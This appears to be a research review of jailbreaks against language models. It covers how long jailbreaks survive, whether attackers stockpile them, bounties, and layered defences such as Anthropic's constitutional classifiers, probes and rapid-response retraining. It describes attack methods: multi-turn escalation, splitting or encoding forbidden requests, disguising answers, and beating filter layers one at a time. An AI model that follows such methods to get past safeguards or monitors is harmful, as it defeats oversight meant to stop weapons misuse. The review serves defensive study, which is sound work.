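| Retraining | Missed, learning from its own verdicts | Missed, learning from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
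| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Retraining the detector monthly on its own verdicts was barely better than not retraining it at all. Its early mistakes went back into its training data, and longer intervals between retraining gave the jailbreaks more time to change. With correct labels, the interval hardly mattered, so the problem was a lack of reliable information about which prompts were attacks.

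The slow decay suggests that hand-written techniques changed much less during 2023 than the constant supply of new prompts implied. A detector trained only on the first month's jailbreaks still caught 94.5% of those in use nine months later. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it, and they left out attacks spread over several messages. The users in their data chose prompts that worked on ChatGPT, whereas Shen and colleagues reworded prompts until they defeated a particular safeguard. A detector would probably go out of date much faster against people who do that.

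The regularly retrained detector also did badly against kinds of attack missing from its training data. It caught only 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers when the researchers used one automated attack method, and 14% when they used another. Retraining the detector on its own verdicts cannot correct this, because it labels most of the new attacks as harmless.

For such cases they built a second system, which checks the main model's answers. If an answer looks harmful, another model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request. The system then combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the small model's answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the harmful prompts from the two automated methods, and its performance did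 not decline over the ten months. It wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the false-alarm rate the researchers set for their main detector, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts. It can act only after the main model has given a harmful answer, so even a perfect version would let a new jailbreak work for a short time.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

All these measurements concern models that developers have long since replaced. Evidence on newer ones consists mostly of single tests.

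Attacks that spread a request over several messages have kept working as a general approach. Microsoft described a gradual version, Crescendo, in 2024. In July 2026, researchers at Cisco got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). Attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time, and no model resisted completely. The test doesn't show that any 2024 prompt still worked, since Cisco's wording may have been quite different from Microsoft's, but it does suggest that two years of patches had not stopped the general approach.

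Published jailbreaks seem to weaken over time. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran 11 of them on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they succeeded less often on newer models. New attacks could still work if developers train against specific published ones without blocking the broader approach behind them.

Any decline also depends partly on how researchers decide that an attack has worked. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model understands the question and answers it completely. They found that the irrelevant material jailbreaks add to an answer can mislead automated judges. For their main test they kept 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that contained no stock refusal phrase, and people still had to check whether each one answered the question. A study that counted every answer without a refusal as a success could report that a jailbreak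 still worked long after it had stopped producing anything useful.

Actual patch times are scarcer. Anthropic took three weeks to patch Claude Fable 5, but the model was offline for most of that time, so this was not a routine repair. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that OpenAI had patched a way around Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT security setting. That flaw exposed a user's chat history, so it was a data leak rather than a jailbreak in the sense of getting the model to give a forbidden answer.

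The table sets out what each piece of evidence measured.

| Source | What it measured | System | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Circulation of prompt families | Prompts mostly aimed at ChatGPT | December 2022 to December 2023 | 42 days on average for small families, 208 for larger ones |
| Shen and colleagues | Average success of 55 prompts | Three versions of GPT-3.5 | March to November 2023 | 68.5%, then 67.1%, then 10.3% |
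| Piet and colleagues | Jailbreaks missed by a fixed detector | Separate classifier | February to December 2023 | Rose from 0.2% to 5.5% |
| Chu and colleagues | Success of published attacks every two weeks | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Early 2024 | Fell on GPT-3.5 when the version changed, nearly flat on GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Time to patch one jailbreak | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Within three weeks of release |
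| Constantin | Success of attacks over several turns | Major chatbots | July 2026 | Up to 88%, with no patch time |

No public series of repeated tests like Chu and colleagues' is known for the models of 2025 and 2026. Dates for individual jailbreaks may exist in developers' safety reports, records of bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) or the work of government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. But a developer is much more likely to publish the history of a jailbreak it has fixed than of one that still works. An average of the published cases would therefore leave out the jailbreaks that last longest, which is the same mistake as in the five-jailbreak example.

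A useful data series would include every serious jailbreak reported in some period, including those not yet fixed. It would record when the developer learned of each one and when the patch reached customers. Testers would keep trying the original wording and new variants on every version still on sale. They could publish the resulting survival curves without publishing the prompts. Developers already hold most of the records needed, but outsiders would struggle to assemble them. Few leading companies have the reporting routes that Gleave looked for, so for most of them there may be no reliable date to count from.

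## Whether attackers hold back their best jailbreaks

Published figures for how long jailbreaks last all come from jailbreaks that somebody shared, used or tested. An attacker who finds a strong jailbreak can instead keep it secret for later.

One reason for attackers to hold back their best jailbreaks is that each use on a hosted model gives the developer another chance to notice and patch the jailbreak. If each harmful conversation has a 2% chance of leading to a patch, the chance of a patch is about 10% over five conversations and 64% over fifty. A jailbreak can also become more valuable as models improve. A thief gains little from jailbreaking a model that writes poor code, but the same jailbreak could be worth a great deal on a later model that can break into company networks.

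### When waiting pays

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, contains a simple model of this choice. If an attacker waits d months before using a jailbreak, its expected value is

U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and h is the jailbreak's half-life in months. The second factor is what a working jailbreak is worth by then, and t is the time the models' capabilities take to double. Using the jailbreak today is worth 1 unit, and each doubling adds another unit. In the essay's example, a jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling.

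An attacker gains by waiting as long as the jailbreak's value grows faster than its chance of survival shrinks. If h is the jailbreak's half-life and t is the time its value takes to double from its starting level, the best delay is h/ln 2 − t, or zero if that is negative. The essay uses 4.3 months for t, based on tests by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI models can complete.

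| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with 1 for immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.35 |

The break-even half-life is t × ln 2, or about three months. If the half-life is shorter than that, the attacker should act at once. The essay concludes that people may be overestimating current safeguards, because they see only the attacks that somebody is willing to reveal today. It adds that some skilled hackers may not have started looking for jailbreaks yet, because current models are too weak to be useful to them.

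### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once. But if the jailbreak survives its first use, the attacker can use it again later. With a half-life of six months, immediate use is worth 1 unit, plus another 1.22 units later if the jailbreak survives, so using it immediately is better than waiting if its chance of surviving is above 18%. With a half-life of 12 months, the threshold is 47%. Waiting makes sense mainly for attackers who expect their first use to give the jailbreak away, such as those who need thousands of conversations. It makes less sense for a spy who needs a few careful answers, or against a developer that rarely patches. According to the essay, some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks.

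The half-life of a jailbreak probably isn't constant either. The old ChatGPT prompts worked for months on fixed versions of the model, then mostly failed on a new one. A new release gives attackers a reason to wait, but it is also when the jailbreak is most likely to stop working. If the next model will be twice as useful to the attacker, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a better than even chance of working on it. Few exact prompts work reliably on many different models, so an attacker would do better to save a general technique.

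The best delay depends heavily on how value grows with capability. If value doubled each time capability did, instead of rising by one unit, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months should wait indefinitely, and anyone else should act at once. If value stopped growing after the first doubling, nobody should wait longer than 4.3 months. METR's figure doesn't show which assumption is more realistic, because it measures the length of tasks that models can complete, not their value to a criminal.

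The essay treats the risk that rivals will find the same jailbreak as something that shortens its half-life. Suppose a jailbreak would have a half-life of six months if only the developer's improvements threatened it. If rivals are just as likely to expose it, the half-life falls to three months and the attacker no longer has a reason to wait. The formula leaves out how rivals react to one another. If two attackers have the same jailbreak, the first to use it may ruin it for the other, so each has a reason to hurry.

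According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. An attacker who could do the same would have little reason to save a jailbreak, because they could find another when they needed it. Hoarding is more plausible for a model such as Claude Fable 5, where FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak and found none.

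The attacker also has to be patient and willing to take risks. If a jailbreak's half-life is 12 months, an attacker who follows the formula has a 53% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal who needs money soon may prefer a smaller, certain profit. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it gives no confirmed case.

### Stockpiled software exploits

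Governments and their contractors stockpile zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examines data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits from a private group whose customers included nation-states. Only 127 of the exploits had the dates and clear status needed to estimate their lifetimes, measured from when the group discovered the flaw to when an outsider disclosed it. The median was 5.07 years and the mean 6.9. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and a quarter more than 9.53.

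These figures are close to what a constant half-life would produce. With a mean of 6.9 years, it would put the median at 4.8 years and the quartiles at 2.0 and 9.6. A constant half-life therefore fits software fairly well, although it looks doubtful for jailbreaks. The main difference is that more of the software lifetimes end early than it predicts.

Outsiders were slow to rediscover stockpiled flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a conference talk with the same title as the report, Ablon said that outsiders typically found and disclosed 0.87% of a stockpile in 90 days and 5.7% in a year. Over the full 14 years, the figure was 40%. At these rates, a government that reveals a flaw gives up a useful weapon and probably doesn't take one away from its rivals. But the study compared a private stockpile with public discoveries, and nobody had data on how much two private stockpiles overlap.

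If jailbreaks had a half-life of 5.07 years, an attacker following the July 2026 formula would wait about seven years, through 19 doublings of capability, which no sensible attacker would plan on. That half-life is probably much too long for jailbreaks, partly because RAND's survival estimate left out 21 exploits whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, apparently without anyone having noticed them. An estimate for jailbreaks would have to count such cases, since retraining can also break a jailbreak by accident.

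The lifetimes of software flaws also vary by product. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues examined 233 known flaws, most of which attackers had exploited. Flaws lasted longest in business IT infrastructure, at 1,115 days on average, and in home networking equipment and similar products, at 1,078. These lifetimes are measured from the last major update before a flaw's discovery to the release of a patch, so they are not directly comparable with the 2017 figures. Makers issued minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. A hosted AI model is more like a phone, because its developer can update it at any time.

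The bigger difference is that a jailbreak of a hosted model runs on the servers of the model's developer, who can see it, while a software exploit runs on the victim's machine, often out of the software maker's sight. None of the exploit developers RAND interviewed thought customers' use had exposed their exploits. When exploits stopped working, they mostly blamed changes to the code and, less often, independent rediscovery, although they did not know how customers used what they bought. Use is therefore more likely to shorten the life of a jailbreak than that of an exploit.

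The owner of a software exploit can also test privately whether it still works. Some developers test theirs about 1,000 times on each configuration of the target. But someone with a jailbreak for a hosted model can test it only by sending it to the company that wants to block it.

The practice of saving a discovery until the target changes does carry over from software exploits to jailbreaks. RAND describes a flaw that attackers could not exploit in the 32-bit version of a system but could in the 64-bit version. Many exploit developers keep track of such flaws because checking old ones takes less effort than finding new ones. But exploits also go unused for more mundane reasons. One team estimated that half of its exploits went unused, partly because it had to guess what customers would want.

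The best-equipped cyber attackers may not depend on their stockpiles of secret exploits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* notes that mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still mainly use known exploits. These keep working because many organisations are slow to install patches. Users of a hosted model don't have to install patches, so a government that wanted jailbreaks might have a greater need for secret ones.

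### Disclosure and bounties

Some people hold back a jailbreak so that the developer can fix it. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who had claimed a month earlier to have broken Fable 5, announced that he had a universal technique and was withholding it for responsible disclosure, which normally means telling the developer privately and allowing time for a patch before publishing. No developer or independent tester has publicly confirmed the technique, and no patch has been publicly attributed to it.

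His announcement is therefore only a claim. He lost nothing by making it, and outsiders cannot test a technique they have not seen. Anthropic had also disputed his claim about Fable 5, saying that the examples he posted did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards (VPNCentral, *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*). But he has a long record of finding jailbreaks and has worked with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards, so his announcement is not absurd.

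Withholding a technique would be a change for Pliny, who usually publishes his methods. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), citing Time magazine, reports that he began doing so after several companies ignored his private warnings. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in a challenge to find new risks in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Pliny posted his jailbreak of those models publicly instead of submitting it. He had less reason to wait in that case, because OpenAI could not patch downloaded copies.

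Companies that want jailbreaks reported privately need somebody to answer the reports, and they can also pay for them. Resilient Cyber reported that a programme for submitting hacking-related jailbreaks had opened on HackerOne, a platform many companies use for bug bounties.

A bounty has to exceed what the jailbreak's owner could earn by using it. Suppose a criminal could make $10,000 today with a jailbreak that has a half-life of 12 months. By waiting, the criminal can expect about $19,000, so a bounty of $15,000 would not be enough. But if bounties attract enough searchers to cut the half-life to three months, waiting no longer pays, and any bounty above $10,000 is a better offer. Those who still refuse to sell then have a reason to use the jailbreak immediately, so the attack comes sooner, though on a less capable model.

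A bounty shortens a jailbreak's half-life more if bounty hunters find the same jailbreaks as serious attackers. RAND reported that people at different skill levels mostly found different kinds of software flaws. Ten of the more than 26,000 researchers signed up with the bounty platform Bugcrowd had earned 23% of its payouts. A programme that attracts thousands of amateurs may therefore do little to expose an expert's best jailbreak. An intelligence agency is also unlikely to sell its jailbreak for a bounty.

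People may be most willing to disclose a discovery when they expect it to stop being useful soon. The group in RAND's study revealed eight of its 207 flaws, in some cases because it believed somebody else was about to find them. A bounty programme could therefore receive many genuine reports and still miss the jailbreaks that people expect to keep working.

### How secrecy distorts the evidence

Jailbreaking an iPhone used to be a public hobby. RBC-Ukraine's *Проблема у самому чипі* ("The problem is in the chip itself"), citing TechCrunch, reports that public tools for it have become rare over the past decade. Exploits now fetch high prices on the black market, and a developer who publishes one helps Apple fix the flaw it uses. When a Barcelona firm published an exploit for iPhones from 2018 and 2019, experts thought that the large companies selling phone-unlocking tools to police probably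 had similar methods already. If so, judging the iPhone's security only by the number of public jailbreaks would have overestimated it.

The same problem affects public tests of AI models. When testers try every jailbreak they know and all fail, they learn little about techniques that others keep secret. Searching for new jailbreaks gives better evidence, because it may rediscover a secret one.

Secrecy can make measured lifetimes too short. If an attacker finds a jailbreak on 1 January, first uses it on 1 September and a patch blocks it ten days later, the public record shows a lifetime of ten days, but the exploit lifetime counted from discovery is more than eight months. The size of the error is unknown because the record omits jailbreaks that never come to light, including any that retraining broke after a week.

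RAND had unusual access, but its data still had this bias. The group supplying the data held back another 20 to 30 exploits, mostly from the later years, because current operations made them too sensitive to share. If most of those still worked, the true lifetimes were somewhat longer than the estimates.

A lack of strong public attacks could mean that attackers are hoarding jailbreaks or that the safeguards are good, so it is not evidence of hoarding. The July 2026 essay makes the testable prediction that the strongest attacks will appear once models become more capable. A burst of jailbreaks after a major release would fit, but publicity seekers also have a reason to wait for launch day, and people search for new jailbreaks when a new model comes out. Developers could find better evidence in their old logs. If someone had briefly tried the same technique months before the attacks began,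 that would suggest they had been saving it.

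## Classifiers, monitoring and rapid patching around the model

A jailbreak that gets past a model's trained refusals is much less useful to an attacker if a separate classifier then blocks the answer. Developers added classifiers because refusals alone stopped too few attacks. In a test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which included many of the most effective attacks then known.

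A classifier has an easier task than the main model because it only has to judge text, which involves less conflict between following instructions and refusing them. The developer can also retrain the classifier without changing the main model, whose other abilities customers depend on.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds its classifiers. Staff first write a list of rules in ordinary language, which the company calls a constitution. For example, the rules for chemical weapons forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without safety training then writes requests in every category and answers them. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the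 classifiers on the results and on harmless requests from contractors. To cover a new danger, staff can change the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic uses classifiers on both inputs and outputs. The input classifier is also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier. After each fragment of the model's answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the threshold is 50% and the estimates after three successive paragraphs are 5%, 20% and 70%, the system stops the answer at the third paragraph, and the user keeps the first two.

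Anthropic designed the system mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many different questions and cannot tell which answers are wrong. If each of ten necessary answers had an independent 60% chance of getting through, the novice would get all ten 0.6% of the time.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, offering up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all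 ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that earned points by being very long. The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

The improved version was much more practical. It reduced the success rate of the machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, increased the computing required by 23.7%, and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. These figures are for rules that covered only chemical weapons. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

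In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

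The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could patch them in a real service. Willison objected that the earlier test looked only for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Gleave's warning about narrow jailbreaks supports this objection.

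### What three imperfect layers can stop

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together let through 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere between. Suppose 5% of attacks use an unfamiliar code, and each layer misses 90% of these and about 5.8% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the failures are independent within each group, 3.7% of attacks get past all three layers, nearly all of them coded. That is 37 times as many as the simple calculation predicts.

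An adaptive attacker makes this worse by noticing which attacks work and repeating them. Someone who sends only coded prompts to the same system will succeed 73% of the time. The 10% miss rate applies only to a particular mixture of attacks, which attackers can change.

Attackers may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. If three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten, an attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a failed attempt needs about 1,000 attempts on average to beat all three. If the system reveals which layer blocked it, and the attacker can keep the part of the prompt that beat the earlier layers, the average falls to about 30.

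Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of their red team's prompts. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Even the 16% rate was low, probably because participants had altered their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that the answers often lacked the harmful details. Adding the input classifier to the safety-trained model reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, so the output classifier missed a quarter of the attacks that had beaten the other layers. A layer can easily have a much lower miss rate on attacks in general, because the ones that reach it have already got past the other layers.

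### The successor system of 2026

Anthropic later found two weaknesses in its first classifiers, both caused by checking requests and answers separately. Attackers could split a forbidden question into pieces, scatter them through a harmless text, and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, such as by giving chemicals innocent names, so that the answer seemed harmless when checked without the question.

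Such tricks give the attacker worse answers, because they make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two of them on a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions correctly, but only 49% with one trick and 32% with the other. The wide gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

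Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the question. The new classifier was harder to evade but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screened everything and passed only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The model has already calculated the numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. If its score is high, the larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

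The next table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
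| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model, a very large reduction. That makes it much easier for a company to leave the protection on for everyone.

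The evidence for greater security is weaker. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The red team spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, but that is less than half the time participants spent on the 2025 public challenge. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence.

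Anthropic announced an 87% fall in refusals, comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the small 2025 sample. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about 32%. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

Layers that work in different ways seem to have less correlated failures and add more protection than layers of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers. But they tested this on about 7,000 stored attacks, and an attacker who adapts to both layers could make them miss more of the same attacks.

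### False positives among millions of requests

If harmful requests are rare enough, even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are for help with a chemical weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests will block 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it will also block about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks will be harmful. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, it would block about 38,000 harmless requests, and only about one in 400 blocked requests would be harmful.

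This may be acceptable when the only consequence is a refused request, but a developer can't ban everyone whose request triggers the classifier once. Using two classifiers in sequence helps because a suspicious score from the first leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second classifier. On the imaginary service, that would be 550,000 requests a day, of which the system would refuse about 5,000.

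Monitoring can treat repeated flags as stronger evidence of a jailbreak attempt than a single flag. If 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests trigger the classifier at random, the chance of three or more flags in 20 requests is about one in seven million, while a jailbreaker may trigger three within minutes.

But false positives are more common for people whose work involves dangerous subjects. If a classifier flags 5% of a toxicologist's requests, she has about a one in 13 chance of at least three flags in 20 requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false positives more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. An automatic ban after three flags would therefore disproportionately affect scientists, so developers need people to review serious cases.

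### Testing attacks with the filters switched on

Many published success rates come from attacks on a model alone, without the filters a commercial service would normally have. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published attacks on seven models and checked whether six filters would have caught them. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. The next table shows some results for GPT-4o. The last three columns give the share of attempts in which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

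| Attack | Success without a filter | Past OpenAI's moderation service | Past Meta's LlamaGuard | Past OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model refines the prompt (PAIR) | 54% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| Request disguised as a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Request rewritten inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 76% | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradual escalation (Crescendo) | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

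An attempt that gets past a filter can still fail, because the model may refuse. The success rate against the whole system cannot exceed either the share of attempts that pass the filter or the success rate against the model alone. For ReNeLLM with LlamaGuard, it is at most 3%, compared with 76% for the model alone. For PAIR with the same filter, it could be as high as 48%. A success rate measured without filters can therefore greatly overstate the danger, by an amount that depends on the attack and the filter.

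Good detection was often expensive. The reasoning model o3 blocked almost everything, but it flagged 14% of the harmless requests. It took about seven seconds and cost nearly one cent per sample, so checking 10 million requests a day would cost $96,000 a day. LlamaGuard was much faster and flagged 6% of the harmless requests. Both models would probably flag a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic, since the ones tested were on sensitive subjects such as the history of bombs.

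In the July 2026 version of their paper, Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tested can be detected by at least one filter. This is of limited use to a developer, who doesn't know in advance which filter will catch a new attack. The developer could run all six, but one of them, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless request in the test, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks means very little.

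Most of the attacks were also designed to defeat a model's refusals rather than to avoid filters, so there was no reason to make the prompts look innocent. Adaptive attacks have beaten filters that stopped every fixed attack, as Nasr and colleagues found with PIGuard. Xin and colleagues' figures are best read as an estimate of what happens when people reuse published attacks against a protected system. The researchers also lacked the budget to make large numbers of attempts, and the models they attacked date from 2023 and 2024.

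### Rapid response to new attacks

Instead of trying to stop every attack in advance, a developer can try to block each new kind soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples this would take. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer finds at least one successful example of the new attack, perhaps by checking old conversations with a slower and more accurate program.
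2. A language model writes about 1,000 variants in the same style, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the input classifier on these variants and on harmless requests, then sets its threshold so that it refuses no more than before.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six kinds of attack on three models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6% on average. For variations the classifier had not seen, such as a different encoding or a longer prompt full of invented examples, the success rate fell by 93.6%.

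This result depended on the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on only the original examples, repeated many times, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time. With 1,000 variants of each example, the rate was 1.3%. A simpler filter that searched for telltale text patterns also worked well on the known attacks, but did much worse on the unseen variations.

These results look far better than those of Long and colleagues, who found that training a model on one language game did not protect it against the next. One possible reason is that an input classifier can learn to flag coded text in general, while the main model must still answer harmless requests in code. Such a classifier might refuse many harmless coded requests, but the test would barely have shown this because its harmless examples came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The classifier was also trained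 on conversations from the same collection, which probably lowered its measured refusal rate.

Peng and colleagues chose the variations before the classifier changed. A real attacker would study the new classifier and look for something it still missed. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the method works might be able to exploit it, and nobody seems to have published a test of this since.

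Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the attack, because the classifier needs examples of it to learn from. Peng and colleagues recommend the approach mainly when misuse requires long use of a jailbroken model, or when people are likely to try a jailbreak on something minor first.

### Turning patches and bans into an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (May 2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues tried to calculate how much misuse such a system would prevent. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer that checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, buys jailbreaks through a bounty programme and updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. The developer aims to stop novices who work alone and have less than $30,000.

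The developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. It adds time for account bans, which a separate team measures by trying to get round the identity checks. The result is E(r), the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r answers. The central equation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day to an unprotected model. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance that the attacker's whole project succeeds after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively. With safeguards, the attacker needs E(r) longer to reach the same chance of success.

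Suppose that a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 20 days. If the developer closes each jailbreak after a day and the novice needs three days to find each one, the project requires 20 jailbreaks and takes 80 days. Suppose also that 100 novices start such a project each year, that 50 would persist for 20 days but only ten for 80, and that one in ten of those who persist long enough succeeds. The safeguards reduce successes from five a year to one. The calculation then subtracts the successes that would have happened without any AI.

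The calculation depends heavily on how much each patch covers. If the novice can get a patched jailbreak working again by rewording it for an hour, the 19 later jailbreaks take little more than two working days in total. The project then takes about 25 days instead of 80, and daily patches deter hardly anyone.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices needed a long time to finish their projects. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts before the risk reaches that level.

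This conclusion depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that misuse is slow. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and that daily updates would probably come too late to stop those harms. Their estimate also leaves out skilled groups, who may need fewer answers and have more money.

Another is that the developer learns of the jailbreak quickly. If attackers use it secretly for two months and the developer then takes a month to respond, the entire three months have gone. Someone who has saved a jailbreak for a later model could do this, although a bounty programme might expose it sooner.

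The developer must also be able and willing to act. Updating a leading model every 24 hours would be much faster than the public record suggests is normal. Anthropic took up to three weeks to patch Claude Fable 5. A company that can't find a fix would have to restrict access and lose revenue based on its own risk estimate. Clymer and colleagues say that estimate comes from a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three months illustrate how to reason about delay and shouldn't be used as a deadline for a real system.

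## What it costs to break a leading model in 2026

Clymer and colleagues' estimate depends on how long an attacker needs to find a working jailbreak, for which they had only illustrative figures. Outside testers have since published real figures for leading models, measured in hours of expert work, dollars, or the share of attempts that succeed. The results seem contradictory because the tests imitated different kinds of attackers.

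### Hours of expert work

Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks in models from most of the leading developers and reports them to the developers to fix. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies said the team had broken every model it had tested, but some had become much harder to break. One model took about ten minutes to break, while another released six months later took more than seven hours.

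That comparison probably overstates the change, because the team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew and hardly had to search. If the later model's developer had blocked only that attack, the team would have had to look for another, and the time would still have risen. But a small rewording takes minutes, and the later model took seven hours to break, so its safeguards probably also stopped close variants of the attack. Davies called time a rough measure and said the team was working on better ones.

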